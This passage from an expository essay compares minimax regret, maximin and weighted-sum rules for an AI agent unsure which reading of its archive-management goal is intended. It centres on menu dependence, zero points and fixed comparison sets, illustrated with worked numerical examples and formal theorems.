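| z (2.8, 2.8, −0.2) | x (1.7, 1.7, 1.7) | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with x again, now worth 0.3 less under every goal. The supplier can then repeat the offers, because equal losses under every goal leave the regrets unchanged. This would work with any fee below 0.5 per swap. An agent that can randomise would accept each swap with a probability of about 63%, so it would lose value more slowly. An agent using the equally weighted average would refuse the first swap, because y is no better than x on average and the swap carries a fee of 0.1.

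A defender of minimax regret can reply that the cycle depends on menus of two. If the agent measures regret against all three original plans, its largest regret is 2 for keeping x and 2.1 for paying to switch to y, so it refuses to switch. But agents in changing environments will often face menus of two, because their only feasible options are their current plan and the latest offer.

Foresight also limits the loss. Suppose the agent knows that the supplier will make these three offers, and that refusing one ends the series. It can then predict that if it accepts z, it will buy back x. So at the second offer it is choosing between y, worth (3.9, 0.9, 0.9), and x after fees, worth 1.7 under every goal. The largest regret is 0.8 for y and 2.2 for x, so the agent keeps y and pays only one fee.

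Hayashi calls correctly predicting one's own later choices "sophistication". It prevents an agent from trading through the whole cycle only if the agent knows which offers are coming, so an agent that assumes each offer is the last will still do so. Sophistication also doesn't make earlier and later choices agree, and Hayashi proves that full agreement over time rules out menu dependence.

The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, who built a theory of choice on anticipated regret, deny that pairwise choices must be transitive. In their view, having x after turning down y is a different experience from having x after turning down z, so a chooser may reasonably value the two differently. Hayashi cites experiments in which Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found that people's choices between bets were not transitive and attributed this to fear of regret.

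This may be a good defence of people who want to avoid that feeling. But the archive agent's regret is only a difference between numbers. The plan it turned down does not affect how many documents the archive keeps, how fast readers find them or how much the archive costs to run. Unless one of the agent's candidate goals gives weight to rejected options, x is worth the same to it whatever x was compared with. Even if the agent's pairwise choices need not be transitive, it has still lost 0.3 under every candidate goal to get a plan it already had.

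The money pump is therefore a strong objection to applying minimax regret separately to each pair of options without looking ahead. It is a weaker objection to the rule itself, because an agent using the rule would avoid the loss if it compared more options at once or knew the offers in advance.

### Irrelevant options in bargaining between moral theories

People who are unsure which moral theory is right face a similar problem to the archive agent, because they may want an action that does tolerably well under several theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties to a negotiation. Their method chooses the option that maximises the Nash product:

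$$\prod_i \bigl(u_i(a) - d_i\bigr)^{p_i}$$

Here $u_i(a)$ is the value of option $a$ under theory $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability the agent assigns to that theory. The disagreement point $d_i$ is the value, under theory $i$, of the outcome if the negotiation failed. Theories don't actually negotiate, so the agent has to choose $d_i$.

The standard derivation of this solution uses IIA as an axiom, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the condition is open to dispute. They mention Luce and Raiffa's suggestion that a negotiator may reasonably expect more when the best achievable result improves, and they think this has about as much merit for moral theories as for people. Minimax regret uses that same best achievable result as its benchmark.

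They find a weaker condition compelling: adding dominated options should not change the choice. Their example is Abdullah, who awards charitable grants and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Application | Value (all species, humans only) |
|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10, 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20, 0 |
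| Eradicating a disease locally | 15, 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50, 0 |

The migraine research is dominated, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think Abdullah should decide as if nobody had submitted it. They warn that it can still affect the choice if the disagreement point depends on it. Suppose Abdullah gives both theories equal probability and sets the disagreement point at the worst value each theory assigns to any application. Without the migraine research, that point is (10, 0) and the disease project wins. With it, the point falls to (−50, 0). The product of the two theories' gains over that point is then 600 for the cash transfers and 585 for the disease project, so Abdullah switches to the cash transfers.

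An agent that maximises expected value makes the same switch if it first rescales each theory's values by their range. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt offer a similar repair for both methods, calculating the disagreement point or the range from undominated options only. They judge the two methods roughly equal on this issue. They tentatively prefer maximising expected value for other reasons, one of which is that the bargaining method can give different answers depending on whether the agent considers two decisions separately or together.

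This gives the critics of minimax regret only partial support. If Abdullah can put the two theories on a fixed common scale, minimax regret picks the disease project with or without the migraine research, so it meets the condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find compelling. Option h in the archive example is not dominated, and the argument against letting it affect the choice requires the full IIA condition.

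### What menu independence would require

The critics' condition is demanding when combined with other plausible ones. Savage, drawing on Chernoff, points out that a consistent idea of the best act amounts to a single ranking of all acts. If that ranking also obeys the sure-thing principle, it practically fixes a probability for each state. Under this principle, an act that is better whether or not some event happens is better overall. Maximin ranks acts without using probabilities, but it violates the sure-thing principle.

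In *A career in statistics*, Chernoff describes a related result. He listed the properties that an objective scientist should require of a decision rule, and found that no rule had all of them when the number of states was finite. When he dropped one requirement, the only rule left was to treat all states as equally likely. He concluded that there could be no objective way of doing science, and held the results back for a few years in the hope that time would resolve the issue.

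If an agent treats its candidate goals as equally likely, its choice depends on how it counts them. When goals 1 and 2 are weighted equally, the agent picks g, as before. Suppose it then splits goal 2 into finding documents by title and finding them by subject, and each plan has the same value under both parts as it had under goal 2. With all three goals weighted equally, the average values become 2 for f, 2 for g and 3 for h, so the agent picks h. Minimax regret still picks f, because repeating a column of the table does not change any plan's largest regret. The agent can avoid this problem by dividing goal 2's original weight between the two parts, but then it needs a reason for the original weight.

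Chernoff told Bather that a coherent procedure has to be Bayesian, which means starting from probabilities and updating them on evidence, but that people cannot carry one out. He never became a Bayesian. His main objection was that the starting probabilities are supposed to come from a person's initial beliefs, and he could not see where those beliefs would come from.

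## The view that menu dependence is reasonable

An agent with no grounds for weighting its candidate goals still has to choose between plans. Defenders of minimax regret argue that every rule it could use has some drawback, and that letting unchosen options affect the choice is easier to justify than the drawbacks of the other rules.

### What an agent loses by neglecting a goal

Suppose the archive's developers let the agent move up to ten hours of staff time a week from indexing to acquiring documents. Each hour it moves gains 0.9 points under goal 1 and loses 0.1 points under goal 2. Moving no hours scores (0, 0), moving all ten scores (9, −1), and the other plans lie on a straight line between these points. Hayashi compares decision rules on a line of this kind, from $(0, 0)$ to $(a, -b)$, with $a$ and $b$ positive.

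Maximin picks (0, 0) however small $b$ is and however large $a$ is, because every other plan has a negative value under goal 2. Hayashi notes that in practice the maximin choice is often to do nothing. A weighted average almost always picks one end of the line. The archive agent would move all ten hours if it gave goal 1 a weight above 10%, and none if the weight were lower. Either choice could be badly wrong under one of the goals.

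Minimax regret picks a point in between. The benchmarks are $a$ under goal 1 and 0 under goal 2. A plan worth $x$ under goal 1 is worth $-bx/a$ under goal 2, so its regrets are $a - x$ and $bx/a$. Moving along the line lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

$$a - x = \frac{b}{a}\,x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = \frac{a^2}{a+b}$$

The rule therefore picks the plan $\left(\frac{a^2}{a+b},\, -\frac{ab}{a+b}\right)$. For the archive agent, this is (8.1, −0.9), which means moving nine of the ten hours.

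Now suppose the developers raise the limit to 20 hours, which extends the line to (18, −2). Under minimax regret, the agent moves 18 hours, which gives (16.2, −1.8). If it stayed at nine hours, its regret under goal 2 would still be 0.9, but its regret under goal 1 would rise from 0.9 to 9.9. Defenders say the agent should respond to this increase, because staying at nine hours would now give up much more under goal 1. In Hayashi's account, whether a choice is wrong depends on what was available, since nobody can worry about failing to choose an option they didn't have.

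Other cautious rules also pick a point between the ends, but their choice does not change when the line gets longer. For example, an agent could average $-e^{-u}$ over the two goals instead of $u$, which makes low values count heavily. It would then move about 2.2 hours whether the limit was 10 or 20. Hayashi objects that the choice made by such rules becomes more seriously wrong under goal 1 as the line gets longer.

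Critics can reply that each additional hour has the same effects as before. If protecting search speed was a good reason to stop at nine hours when ten were available, it is still a good reason when 20 are available. Moving nine hours also leaves the archive no worse off than it did before the limit rose, so the extra 9 points of regret are a loss only for an agent that already cares about falling short of what was possible.

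The example is more damaging to maximin, whose choice depends on the arbitrary zero point of goal 2. If we add $c$ points to every value under goal 2, with $c$ between 0 and 10, a maximin agent moves exactly $c$ hours, so it could move anything from none to all ten. A minimax regret agent moves nine hours whatever $c$ is.

### Zero points in a new model

Moving a utility function's zero point doesn't change any choice between outcomes or lotteries, so no one could tell from the agent's earlier choices where the zero of "usefulness" was. When the agent carries the goal into its new model, it has to pick a zero for each interpretation of the goal.

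Goal 1 could measure the number of documents relative to an empty archive or relative to today's archive. If the new model represents other libraries, goal 1 could also count the copies they hold. The agent cannot affect those copies, so they would add the same large number to every plan's value under goal 1. Each plan's lowest value would then be its value under goal 2, so maximin would ignore goal 1, but the regrets would not change. Anderson and Zachary's hydrogen example raises the same problem, and they add that such costs are often hard to estimate.

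The zero points are less arbitrary if both readings must agree with the old model about familiar cases. The old model gave today's archive a single score. Requiring goals 1 and 2 to give the archive that same score fixes their zero points relative to each other. A second familiar archive with a different score would also fix their units relative to each other.

This works if the two readings agree about every archive the old model scored and differ only over new plans. If they disagree about any of those archives, the zero points depend on which archive the agent uses as its reference. Maximin is also unattractive when today's archive is the reference and the agent can leave it unchanged, because the agent would then reject any plan that made the archive even slightly worse under either goal, however much better it became under the other.

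### A theorem about zero points

The strongest argument for menu dependence is a theorem that limits what any other rule can do. Write each option as the list of its values, $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$, and write $u \succsim v$ when $u$ ranks at least as high as $v$. Suppose a ranking meets four conditions:

- It is complete, transitive and continuous, so it compares every pair of options without cycles or jumps.
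- It is monotonic, meaning that an option that is better under every goal ranks higher.
- It ignores other options, so the order of two options depends only on their own values.
- It ignores zero points, so adding a constant to every value under one goal changes nothing.

Then the ranking is a fixed weighted sum. There are weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, none of them negative and at least one positive, such that:

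$$u \succsim v \iff \sum_i w_i u_i \ge \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The statisticians David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick published a version of this result in 1954. The proof starts from the condition on zero points, which lets us subtract $v$ from both options without changing their order. Option $u$ therefore ranks above $v$ exactly when the difference $u - v$ ranks above an option worth zero under every goal. So the ranking depends only on whether each difference is an improvement, a worsening or neutral.

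The sum of two improvements $d$ and $e$ is also an improvement, because $d + e$ ranks above $e$, which ranks above zero. Half of an improvement is an improvement too, because two changes that are neutral or worse cannot add up to an improvement. Repeating these steps shows that every positive fractional multiple of an improvement is an improvement, and continuity extends this to all positive multiples. The improvements therefore form a convex cone, a region that contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members. The worsenings form its mirror image, because undoing an improvement makes things worse.

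The neutral differences can also be added, scaled and reversed, so they form a flat surface through zero. By continuity, every path from an improvement to a worsening crosses this surface, so it divides the space in two, as a line does when there are two goals and a plane does when there are three. The improvements fill the half-space on one side, and the weights give the direction perpendicular to the surface, pointing into that side. No weight can be negative, because a large enough gain under that goal would then make an option rank lower even if it were better under every goal.

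For example, suppose an agent with two goals thinks that gaining 2 points under goal 1 exactly makes up for losing 1 point under goal 2. The theorem implies that the agent must accept this exchange rate however well or badly the archive is already doing under either goal, so goal 2 has twice the weight of goal 1.

Anderson and Zachary reach the same conclusion for rules based on regret in Lemma 2 of their paper. Suppose a rule minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of a decision's regrets, and at least three decisions are available. If changing the costs of a third decision never alters how the rule ranks the other two, the rule must be equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

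The first step of Anderson and Zachary's proof relates the two conditions. Changing the third decision's cost in one scenario can move the benchmark there, which adds the same amount to the regrets of the other two, as adding h did to f and g. For a function of regrets, this is the same as adding a constant to one goal. A regret-based rule that ignores the third decision must therefore also ignore such constants, and the rest of the argument follows the one above. Their proof also works if regret is the distance from the average result of all decisions instead of the best, but they could not extend it to the median.

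*Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) proves a related theorem in welfare economics about a planner who ranks policies using the utilities of several people. The planner's ranking of two policies may depend only on the utilities those policies produce. Moving one person's zero point must not change the ranking, and a policy that is better for someone and worse for nobody must rank higher. Swapping people's names must also make no difference (anonymity). The only ranking that meets these conditions is by the unweighted sum of utilities. The proof, adapted from Milnor, does not require continuity.

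We can apply their method to options f and h, worth (2, 2) and (−1, 5), which both add up to 4. Subtracting the smaller value in each position from both options leaves (3, 0) and (0, 3), and doesn't change how the options rank. By anonymity, these rank equally, so f and h do too. Option g is worth (4, 1). Taking half a point from each of its values gives (3.5, 0.5), which also adds up to 4 and therefore ranks level with f. Since g is better than (3.5, 0.5) under both goals, it ranks above f.

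d’Aspremont and Gevers also show how much depends on which comparisons between people make sense. Their conditions for the sum allow the planner to compare gains but not levels. The planner can say that one person gains more than another, but not that one is worse off. If the planner can instead compare levels but not gains, and meets two further conditions that the sum also satisfies, the result is leximin. This is maximin with ties broken by the next-lowest value. An agent choosing between the sum and maximin should therefore ask whether it can compare gains or levels across its candidate goals. The argument about zero points suggests that it can compare gains more easily.

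### What each rule gives up

When the theorem is applied to candidate goals, no rule that meets its conditions can reward hedging. Suppose one plan is worth 10 under the first goal and 0 under the second, another is worth 0 under the first and 10 under the second, and a compromise is worth 5 under each. Under any weighted sum, the compromise scores halfway between the other two plans, so it can't be better than both. An agent that strictly prefers the compromise to both of them must break one of the theorem's conditions.

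| Rule | Can prefer a compromise to both extremes | Ignores zero points | Satisfies IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes | Yes | No |

A less extreme form of caution, choosing by the average of $-e^{-u}$, doesn't avoid the trade-off. It satisfies IIA and leads to a compromise of moving 2.2 hours of staff time. But adding one point to every value under goal 2 raises that to 3.2 hours, so the result also depends on the zero point.

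Defenders can therefore say that an agent who hedges without relying on arbitrary zero points has to accept menu dependence. If the agent wants a complete ranking on every menu, the order of two options has to depend on something besides their values. In minimax regret, it also depends on the highest values on the menu.

The agent could instead give up completeness. It might rank one option above another only when every weight for goal 1 between, say, 25% and 75% favours the first. This ranking doesn't depend on zero points or on other options. However, it leaves f and g unranked, because a weight of 25% favours f and a weight of 75% favours g. The agent still needs a further rule to choose between them, and the trade-off may return in that rule.

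A critic can also question whether a cautious agent should always ignore zero points. Suppose another library gives the archive documents worth 5 points under goal 1, whatever the agent does. This is a real change, unlike relabelling a scale. The agent might reasonably think that goal 1 is now well served and pay more attention to search speed, but under minimax regret its choice stays the same.

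Defenders can answer that if extra documents matter less in a larger archive, the values under goal 1 should already reflect this. The plans' gains under goal 1, and the regrets that depend on them, would then shrink after the gift. If extra documents matter just as much as before, the gift is no reason to give up documents for speed. This answer is persuasive only if the two goals' levels cannot be compared. If the agent knows that the archive is doing well under goal 1 and badly under goal 2, having to ignore that knowledge is a drawback of using minimax regret.

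Minimax regret also needs a common unit for the values under different goals. If we multiply every value under goal 2 by $k$ in the original staffing example, the agent moves $90/(9+k)$ hours, which is nine hours when $k$ is 1 and five when $k$ is 9. In a weighted sum, multiplying a goal's values by $k$ has the same effect as multiplying its weight by $k$. An agent that uses minimax regret therefore doesn't have to assign probabilities to its candidate goals, but it still has to decide how many documents a second of search time is worth. A mistake about the unit could affect its choice as much as a mistake about the probabilities.

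Without a common unit, any rule that satisfies the planner's version of independence would face a worse problem. d'Aspremont and Gevers restate a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about a planner who cannot compare either levels or gains in utility between people. If the ranking of two policies depends only on people's utilities for those policies, and it favours any policy that is better for someone and worse for nobody, one person's preferences must always prevail. For the archive agent, this would mean relying on a single reading of its goal.

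### When the menu affects what an option means

In an example from Sen (1993), a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in a bowl may take one when there are two. Adding a second apple, which the guest leaves, changes the choice from nothing to an apple, just as adding option h changes the archive agent's choice from g to f. Sen argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. The guest's choices are consistent because both follow the norm of not taking the last apple.

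The guest's choices are consistent with IIA if we describe the options more fully. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, and the guest wants to avoid only the first. But if every change to the menu turned each option into a new one, no two choices could conflict, and IIA would rule out nothing. A change in description therefore needs a reason, such as the guest's concern for the other diners.

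*Le comportement et le concept de choix* (2013) re-examines Sen's examples. It questions the claim that no formal consistency condition is compelling without exception, but supports the claim that such a condition is compelling only under certain assumptions about preferences. For an agent with several candidate goals, the relevant assumption is that a plan's value under each goal does not depend on which other plans are available. The archive's instruction fits this assumption because rejected plans affect neither the number of documents nor the search time.

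If the developers had instead asked the agent to "make the most of the archive's budget", a plan's success might depend on what else the budget could have bought. The agent could then score a plan under each candidate goal by how far it falls short of the best available plan. Applying maximin to those scores gives the same choices as minimax regret, and the menu would matter because of what the developers wanted. This defence covers only instructions about making good use of opportunities.

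A menu can also carry information. A diner who dislikes snails might order salmon in an unfamiliar restaurant, then switch to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves snails, because only good restaurants are likely to offer them and the steak is therefore probably good. This does not justify the menu dependence of minimax regret, which comes from changes in the benchmark and not from new evidence, as in the case of the archive's modest indexing tool.

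The remaining possibility is a norm of fairness between the goals. Hayashi points out that theories of cooperative bargaining often let the outcome depend on what each party could have obtained. One such theory, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. On this view, the availability of h strengthens goal 2's claim because it makes a larger gain in the archive's speed possible, so moving from g to f is a fair response. The banquet committee in Savage's example compromised on duck for this reason.

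However, the candidate goals are guesses about what the developers want, and unlike committee members, they have no interests to neglect. If goal 1 is right, the agent wrongs nobody by neglecting goal 2. Fairness would matter if two developers had written the instruction together, one wanting more documents and the other faster searches, because the agent would be acting for both. In the original example, the agent is uncertain about a single goal, so fairness between its guesses is not a good reason to change its choice.

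### Reversals as a sign of missing probabilities

A more modest defence builds on Stoye's reading of IIA failures as a sign of ambiguity, the economists' term for uncertainty without settled probabilities. An agent that minimised expected regret under a single probability distribution would not reverse its choice, so a reversal suggests that the agent has no such distribution.

Suppose the archive agent has a range of probabilities for goal 1 and minimises its largest expected regret over that range. Whether h changes its choice depends on the width of the range.

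| Chance of goal 1 | Largest expected regrets: f, g | Choice | Largest expected regrets: f, g, h | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 75% | 1.5, 0.75 | g | 2.75, 3, 3.75 | f |
| 40% to 60% | 1.2, 0.6 | g | 2.6, 2.4, 3 | g |
| 50% | 1, 0.5 | g | 2.5, 2, 2.5 | g |

Option f has a higher expected value than g only when the chance of goal 1 is below one third. The widest range includes probabilities above and below one third, so the agent has not settled which option is better. In the other two rows, g is better at every probability the agent considers, and h makes no difference.

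This holds in general. If g has a lower expected regret than f at every probability in the range, then at the probability where g's expected regret is largest, f's is even larger, so f's maximum is above g's. Adding another option cannot change this, because it changes the expected regrets of f and g by the same amount at each probability. A new option can therefore reverse the order of two others only if the agent's evidence leaves open which of them has the lower expected regret.

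This makes menu dependence less alarming, since the menu never leads the agent to choose f when g is better under all its probabilities. If the developers see the agent switch from g to f when h appears, they also learn that their instruction has not settled whether goal 1 has at least a one-third chance of being right, and they can clarify it.

But explaining when reversals occur does not justify them. Maximin applied to the same range of probabilities never violates IIA, although an agent using it is just as uncertain. Its uncertainty instead leads to reversals like the earlier one with the coin toss. So an agent without settled probabilities can avoid menu dependence, but if it does this by using maximin, its choices will depend on where its goals' zero points lie.

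## The view that the comparison set should be fixed

Minimax regret is menu-dependent because its benchmarks change with the menu. A third view keeps regret but fixes the comparison set, so the options the agent measures regret against may differ from the ones it can choose.

### Two sets instead of one

Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, separate the comparison set $C$ from the feasible set $M$, so that the agent can compute regret relative to $C$ and choose from $M$. They remark that earlier authors usually measured regret against the options still feasible, without commenting on this practice.

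Suppose the archive agent keeps f, g and h in its comparison set even when it can't carry out all three. The benchmarks then stay at 4 and 5, so the agent picks f whether or not h is possible. If it took its benchmarks from the menu instead, it would switch to g when h became impossible.

Minimax regret is equivalent to maximin applied to value minus benchmark. Here these differences are −2 and −3 for f, 0 and −4 for g, and −5 and 0 for h, so f has the highest minimum. With a fixed comparison set, each benchmark is a constant, $b_i$, that does not depend on the menu, so IIA holds as it does for ordinary maximin.

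With two goals, fixing the standard means choosing one number, the gap between the benchmarks, $d = b_2 - b_1$. Raising both benchmarks by one point adds one point to every regret, so it doesn't change the agent's choice. From the menu of f, g and h, the agent picks g if $d$ is below −1, f if it is between −1 and 3, and h if it is above 3. Benchmarks of 4 and 5 give a gap of 1, so the agent picks f, while benchmarks of 4 and 2 give a gap of −2, so it picks g. IIA holds for every gap, so it gives no reason to choose one over another.

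### The options available at the start

One way to fix the comparison set is to include everything the agent could have done when it began. The set then includes forgone options, which the agent's own earlier actions have removed. Keeping them prevents some reversals over time, but it makes the agent judge its plans against things it can no longer do. For example, once h is unavailable, no plan can reach 5 under goal 2, but the agent still prefers f to g because h remains in the comparison set.

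Hayashi assumes that choices can depend on the options available now but not on those available earlier. Halpern and Leung note that consequentialists, who think only the future should matter, consider it irrational to care about forgone options. But they point out that people do care, for example when comparing a new job with what a different career might have offered.

Using the starting options also makes the choice depend on history. Suppose one archive agent starts with f, g and h and then loses h, while another starts with only f and g. They now have the same options and the same candidate goals, but the first has benchmarks of 4 and 5 and picks f, while the second has benchmarks of 4 and 2 and picks g.

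Options that arrive later cause a further problem. If h becomes available to the second agent and its comparison set stays the same, h has regrets of 5 and −3. The second is negative because h beats the benchmark for goal 2. The agent stays with g. If it adds h to the comparison set instead, it switches from g to f, which is the original reversal.

A comparison set that covered every possible option would not depend on where the agent started. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* uses a set of this kind to learn how much weight stakeholders give to different outcomes. As *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) explains, a limit on regret for one feasible set does not generally hold for another. It therefore considers measuring regret over a fixed domain, which contains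 every list of non-negative weights whose squares add up to 1. If the true weights are $u$, the best member of that domain is $u$ itself, with a score of $u \cdot u = 1$. An estimate $\hat u$ scores $u \cdot \hat u$, so its regret is:

$$1 - u \cdot \hat u = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u - \hat u \rVert^2$$

If this regret stays below $\varepsilon^2/2$, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true weights, whatever policies become available later. This is useful for learning a utility function. But if such a wide comparison set were used to choose a plan, the benchmarks could come from plans that nobody can ever carry out.

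Halpern and Leung suggest a compromise in which each compared option has a weight, and recently forgone options could count for more than older ones. The agent multiplies its regret against each option by that option's weight, $w_x$, and then takes the largest result:

$$\max_i \; \max_{x \in C} \; w_x \bigl[u_i(x) - u_i(a)\bigr]$$

Suppose f and g are feasible and have a weight of 1, while h is a forgone option with weight $w$. The largest weighted regret is the larger of 2 and $3w$ for f, and the larger of 1 and $4w$ for g. The agent picks f when $w$ is above 0.5 and g when it is below. If $w$ falls past 0.5 over time, the agent will switch plans even though its options and goals haven't changed. Constant weights would preserve IIA, but somebody would have to choose them.

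### What would happen without the agent

Another possible standard is the outcome if the agent does nothing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give a reason to use this standard instead of the best available result. Performance can fall short of the best case and still be beneficial, so we cannot tell from the size of the shortfall whether a result is harmful or merely suboptimal. In the archive example, we cannot tell from g's regret of 4 under goal 2 whether searches would be slower than if the developers had never used the agent.

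Marklund and colleagues define the baseline value as the value reached when nobody deploys the agent, and they count anything below it as detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase performs below the baseline but hardly causes a catastrophe, so they add a second, usually much lower, reference value to measure how bad a result is. They define a performance measure for studying the risks of misaligned AI and do not propose the decision rule discussed here. Their measure also averages over the designer's uncertainty, while the rule uses the worst candidate goal.

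The outcome without the agent may differ from the present situation because people will continue to act. In a small simulated world that Marklund and colleagues use as an illustration, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting state and 3.7 from improvements that people are expected to make later.

Suppose that without the agent, the archive's staff would buy some documents and improve the index a little, bringing the archive to 1 under goal 1 and 1.5 under goal 2.

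| Option | Value (goal 1, goal 2) | Gain over doing nothing | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1, 1.5 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| f | 2, 2 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| g | 4, 1 | 3, −0.5 | −0.5 |
| h | −1, 5 | −2, 3.5 | −2 |

The agent picks f. If f were unavailable, it would do nothing, giving up g's 3-point gain under goal 1 to avoid a 0.5-point loss under goal 2. Ordinary minimax regret would pick g over doing nothing, because the largest regret is 0.5 for g and 3 for doing nothing.

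If doing nothing is an option, the agent rejects every option that loses under even one goal, as it does under maximin when today's archive is the reference. Adding candidate goals makes this worse, because another goal can lower an option's lowest gain but never raise it, while the score for doing nothing stays at 0.

This caution can also exclude good options. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) built a simulated robot that treats its reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted and plans for the worst of several possible rewards. The robot avoided lava, which the designer had forgotten to mention. They warn that such a robot would also avoid something unfamiliar but good, such as a giant pot of gold.

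In some settings, people want to return to the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) considers a company that has a working policy and an imperfect model of its business. The method looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the current one, across every version of the model that fits the known error. If no policy guarantees an improvement, the company can keep its current one. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also uses worst-case improvement as one of two criteria for deciding who should receive a service such as job training when the data may be biased. If the baseline is no training, any group that training might harm does not receive it under this criterion.

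Petrik and colleagues compare the new policy with the old one within each version of the model. The standard test instead requires the new policy's worst result to be at least as good as the old policy's best, and even the old policy can fail that test. Doing nothing at the archive would fail it because its value ranges from 1 to 1.5.

They also show that a lottery can guarantee an expected improvement when none of the options in it does. In their example, one action improves on the baseline by 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and the other does the reverse. Choosing each with a 50% chance gives an expected improvement of 0.5 in both cases. Similarly, the archive agent's earlier lottery, with a 60% chance of g and a 40% chance of h, has an expected gain over doing nothing of 1 point under goal 1 and 1.1 under goal 2. The agent could therefore accept the lottery while rejecting each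 plan on its own. But after the draw, it would carry out a plan that loses under one of its goals.

### A short list of benchmark strategies

Developers could also write a short list of strategies to compare the agent's performance with. In *Dynamic Benchmark Targeting*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2017) present a method that uses no model of the environment and is designed to perform nearly as well as every strategy on such a list. In one example, a retailer who cannot predict demand has a list of two strategies: restock to a fixed quantity every day, or restock to an upper level whenever stock falls below a lower one. The method combines the two strategies' recommendations and gives more weight to the strategy that has recently done better.

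With daily decisions and an annual interest rate of 5%, the retailer's discounted average profit from any day onwards falls short of the better strategy's by at most 4.3% of the range of possible daily profits. The limit rises to 5.5% with four strategies and 6.5% with ten. Adding a strategy therefore weakens the guarantee, though it may improve results if the strategy turns out to be very good. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk leave open how to choose the list of strategies.

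The guarantee does not carry over to the archive agent, because the retailer learns every day how well each strategy would have done, while the agent may never learn which reading of its instruction was right. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk also assume that the decision maker's choices do not affect the benchmark strategies' recommendations or the states of the environment. In their example of what can go wrong otherwise, someone has to guess a sequence of zeros and ones. If the first guess is right, the same number repeats forever, but if it is wrong, every later number is random. Either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would have been right every time, but nobody can guarantee more than half of that payoff. The archive agent faces similar risks, because it cannot recover documents it has thrown out.

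The agent can still use a list to set its benchmarks. Suppose the list contains two routine plans. The plan for buying documents is worth 3 under goal 1 and 1 under goal 2, and the plan for indexing is worth 1 and 3. The benchmarks are then 3 and 3, and the agent picks f because its largest regret is 1, while g's is 2. If the developers add a more ambitious buying plan, worth 5 under goal 1 and −2 under goal 2, the benchmarks become 5 and 3. The largest regrets are now 3 for f and 2 for g, so the agent picks g. The list does not change when the agent's options do, but the agent's choice depends on which plans the developers put on it.

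### The mean and median of the menu

Anderson and Zachary generalise regret by replacing the menu's best result with another summary of the menu's results. Mean regret measures how far an option falls short of the menu's average value under each goal, and median regret uses the middle value instead. They have in mind a planner whom others will later judge against the typical result instead of the best one.

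These standards still move with the menu. On the menu of f and g, the mean and median are both 3 under goal 1 and 1.5 under goal 2. The largest shortfalls are 1 for f and 0.5 for g, so the agent picks g. Adding h produces the same reversal as before:

| Standard on the menu f, g, h | Level (goal 1, goal 2) | Largest shortfalls: f, g, h | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.67, 2.67 | 0.67, 1.67, 2.67 | f |
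| Median | 2, 2 | 0, 1, 3 | f |

Under either standard, a dominated option can also change the agent's choice. Suppose that instead of h, the agent finds a plan worth 0 under goal 1 and 1.5 under goal 2, which is worse than f under both. The mean and median are then both 2 under goal 1 and 1.5 under goal 2. The largest shortfall is now 0 for f and 0.5 for g, so adding the dominated plan has changed the choice from g to f. Ordinary minimax regret would still choose g. The median does have the advantage of being less affected by extremely good or bad options.

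One of the reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried has a similar problem. It is a smoothed version of the best reward, computed by summing the exponentials of the rewards of all possible trajectories and taking the logarithm. In the archive example, when h is available, this reference point is about 4.13 under goal 1 and 5.07 under goal 2, and the agent picks f. Without h, the values are about 4.13 and 2.31, and the agent picks g.

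### Choosing zero points by hand

The main objection to fixed benchmarks is that someone has to choose them, and that choice may be as arbitrary as the choice of zero points in maximin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the zero-point problem with an example involving two actions. If the designer shifts the description of the options so that one action scores zero under every candidate reward, a robot that plans for the worst case will take that action unless the other is better under every reward. They call this clearly undesirable because the zeros are usually arbitrary.

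The same applies to the archive agent. Making a single option the standard gives that option a regret of zero under both goals, so it wins unless another option is better under both. Depending on the standard, the agent can pick any of the three plans:

| Fixed standard | Benchmarks (goal 1, goal 2) | Choice from f, g, h |
|---|---|---|
| Best of f, g and h | 4, 5 | f |
| Best of f and g | 4, 2 | g |
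| Doing nothing | 1, 1.5 | f |
| Option g | 4, 1 | g |
| Option h | −1, 5 | h |

Developers can avoid part of this objection by defining the standard as an outcome instead of a pair of numbers. Suppose they store the benchmarks 4 and 5, and someone later adds 3 points to every value under goal 2. The agent would switch from f to g, although only the scale has changed. If the developers had defined the standard as the best of f, g and h, its value under goal 2 would also have risen by 3, and the agent's choice would have stayed the same. The theorem about zero points does not rule this out, because it covers rankings that depend only on the options' own values, and this ranking also depends on a reference outcome. The developers still have to decide which outcome to use.

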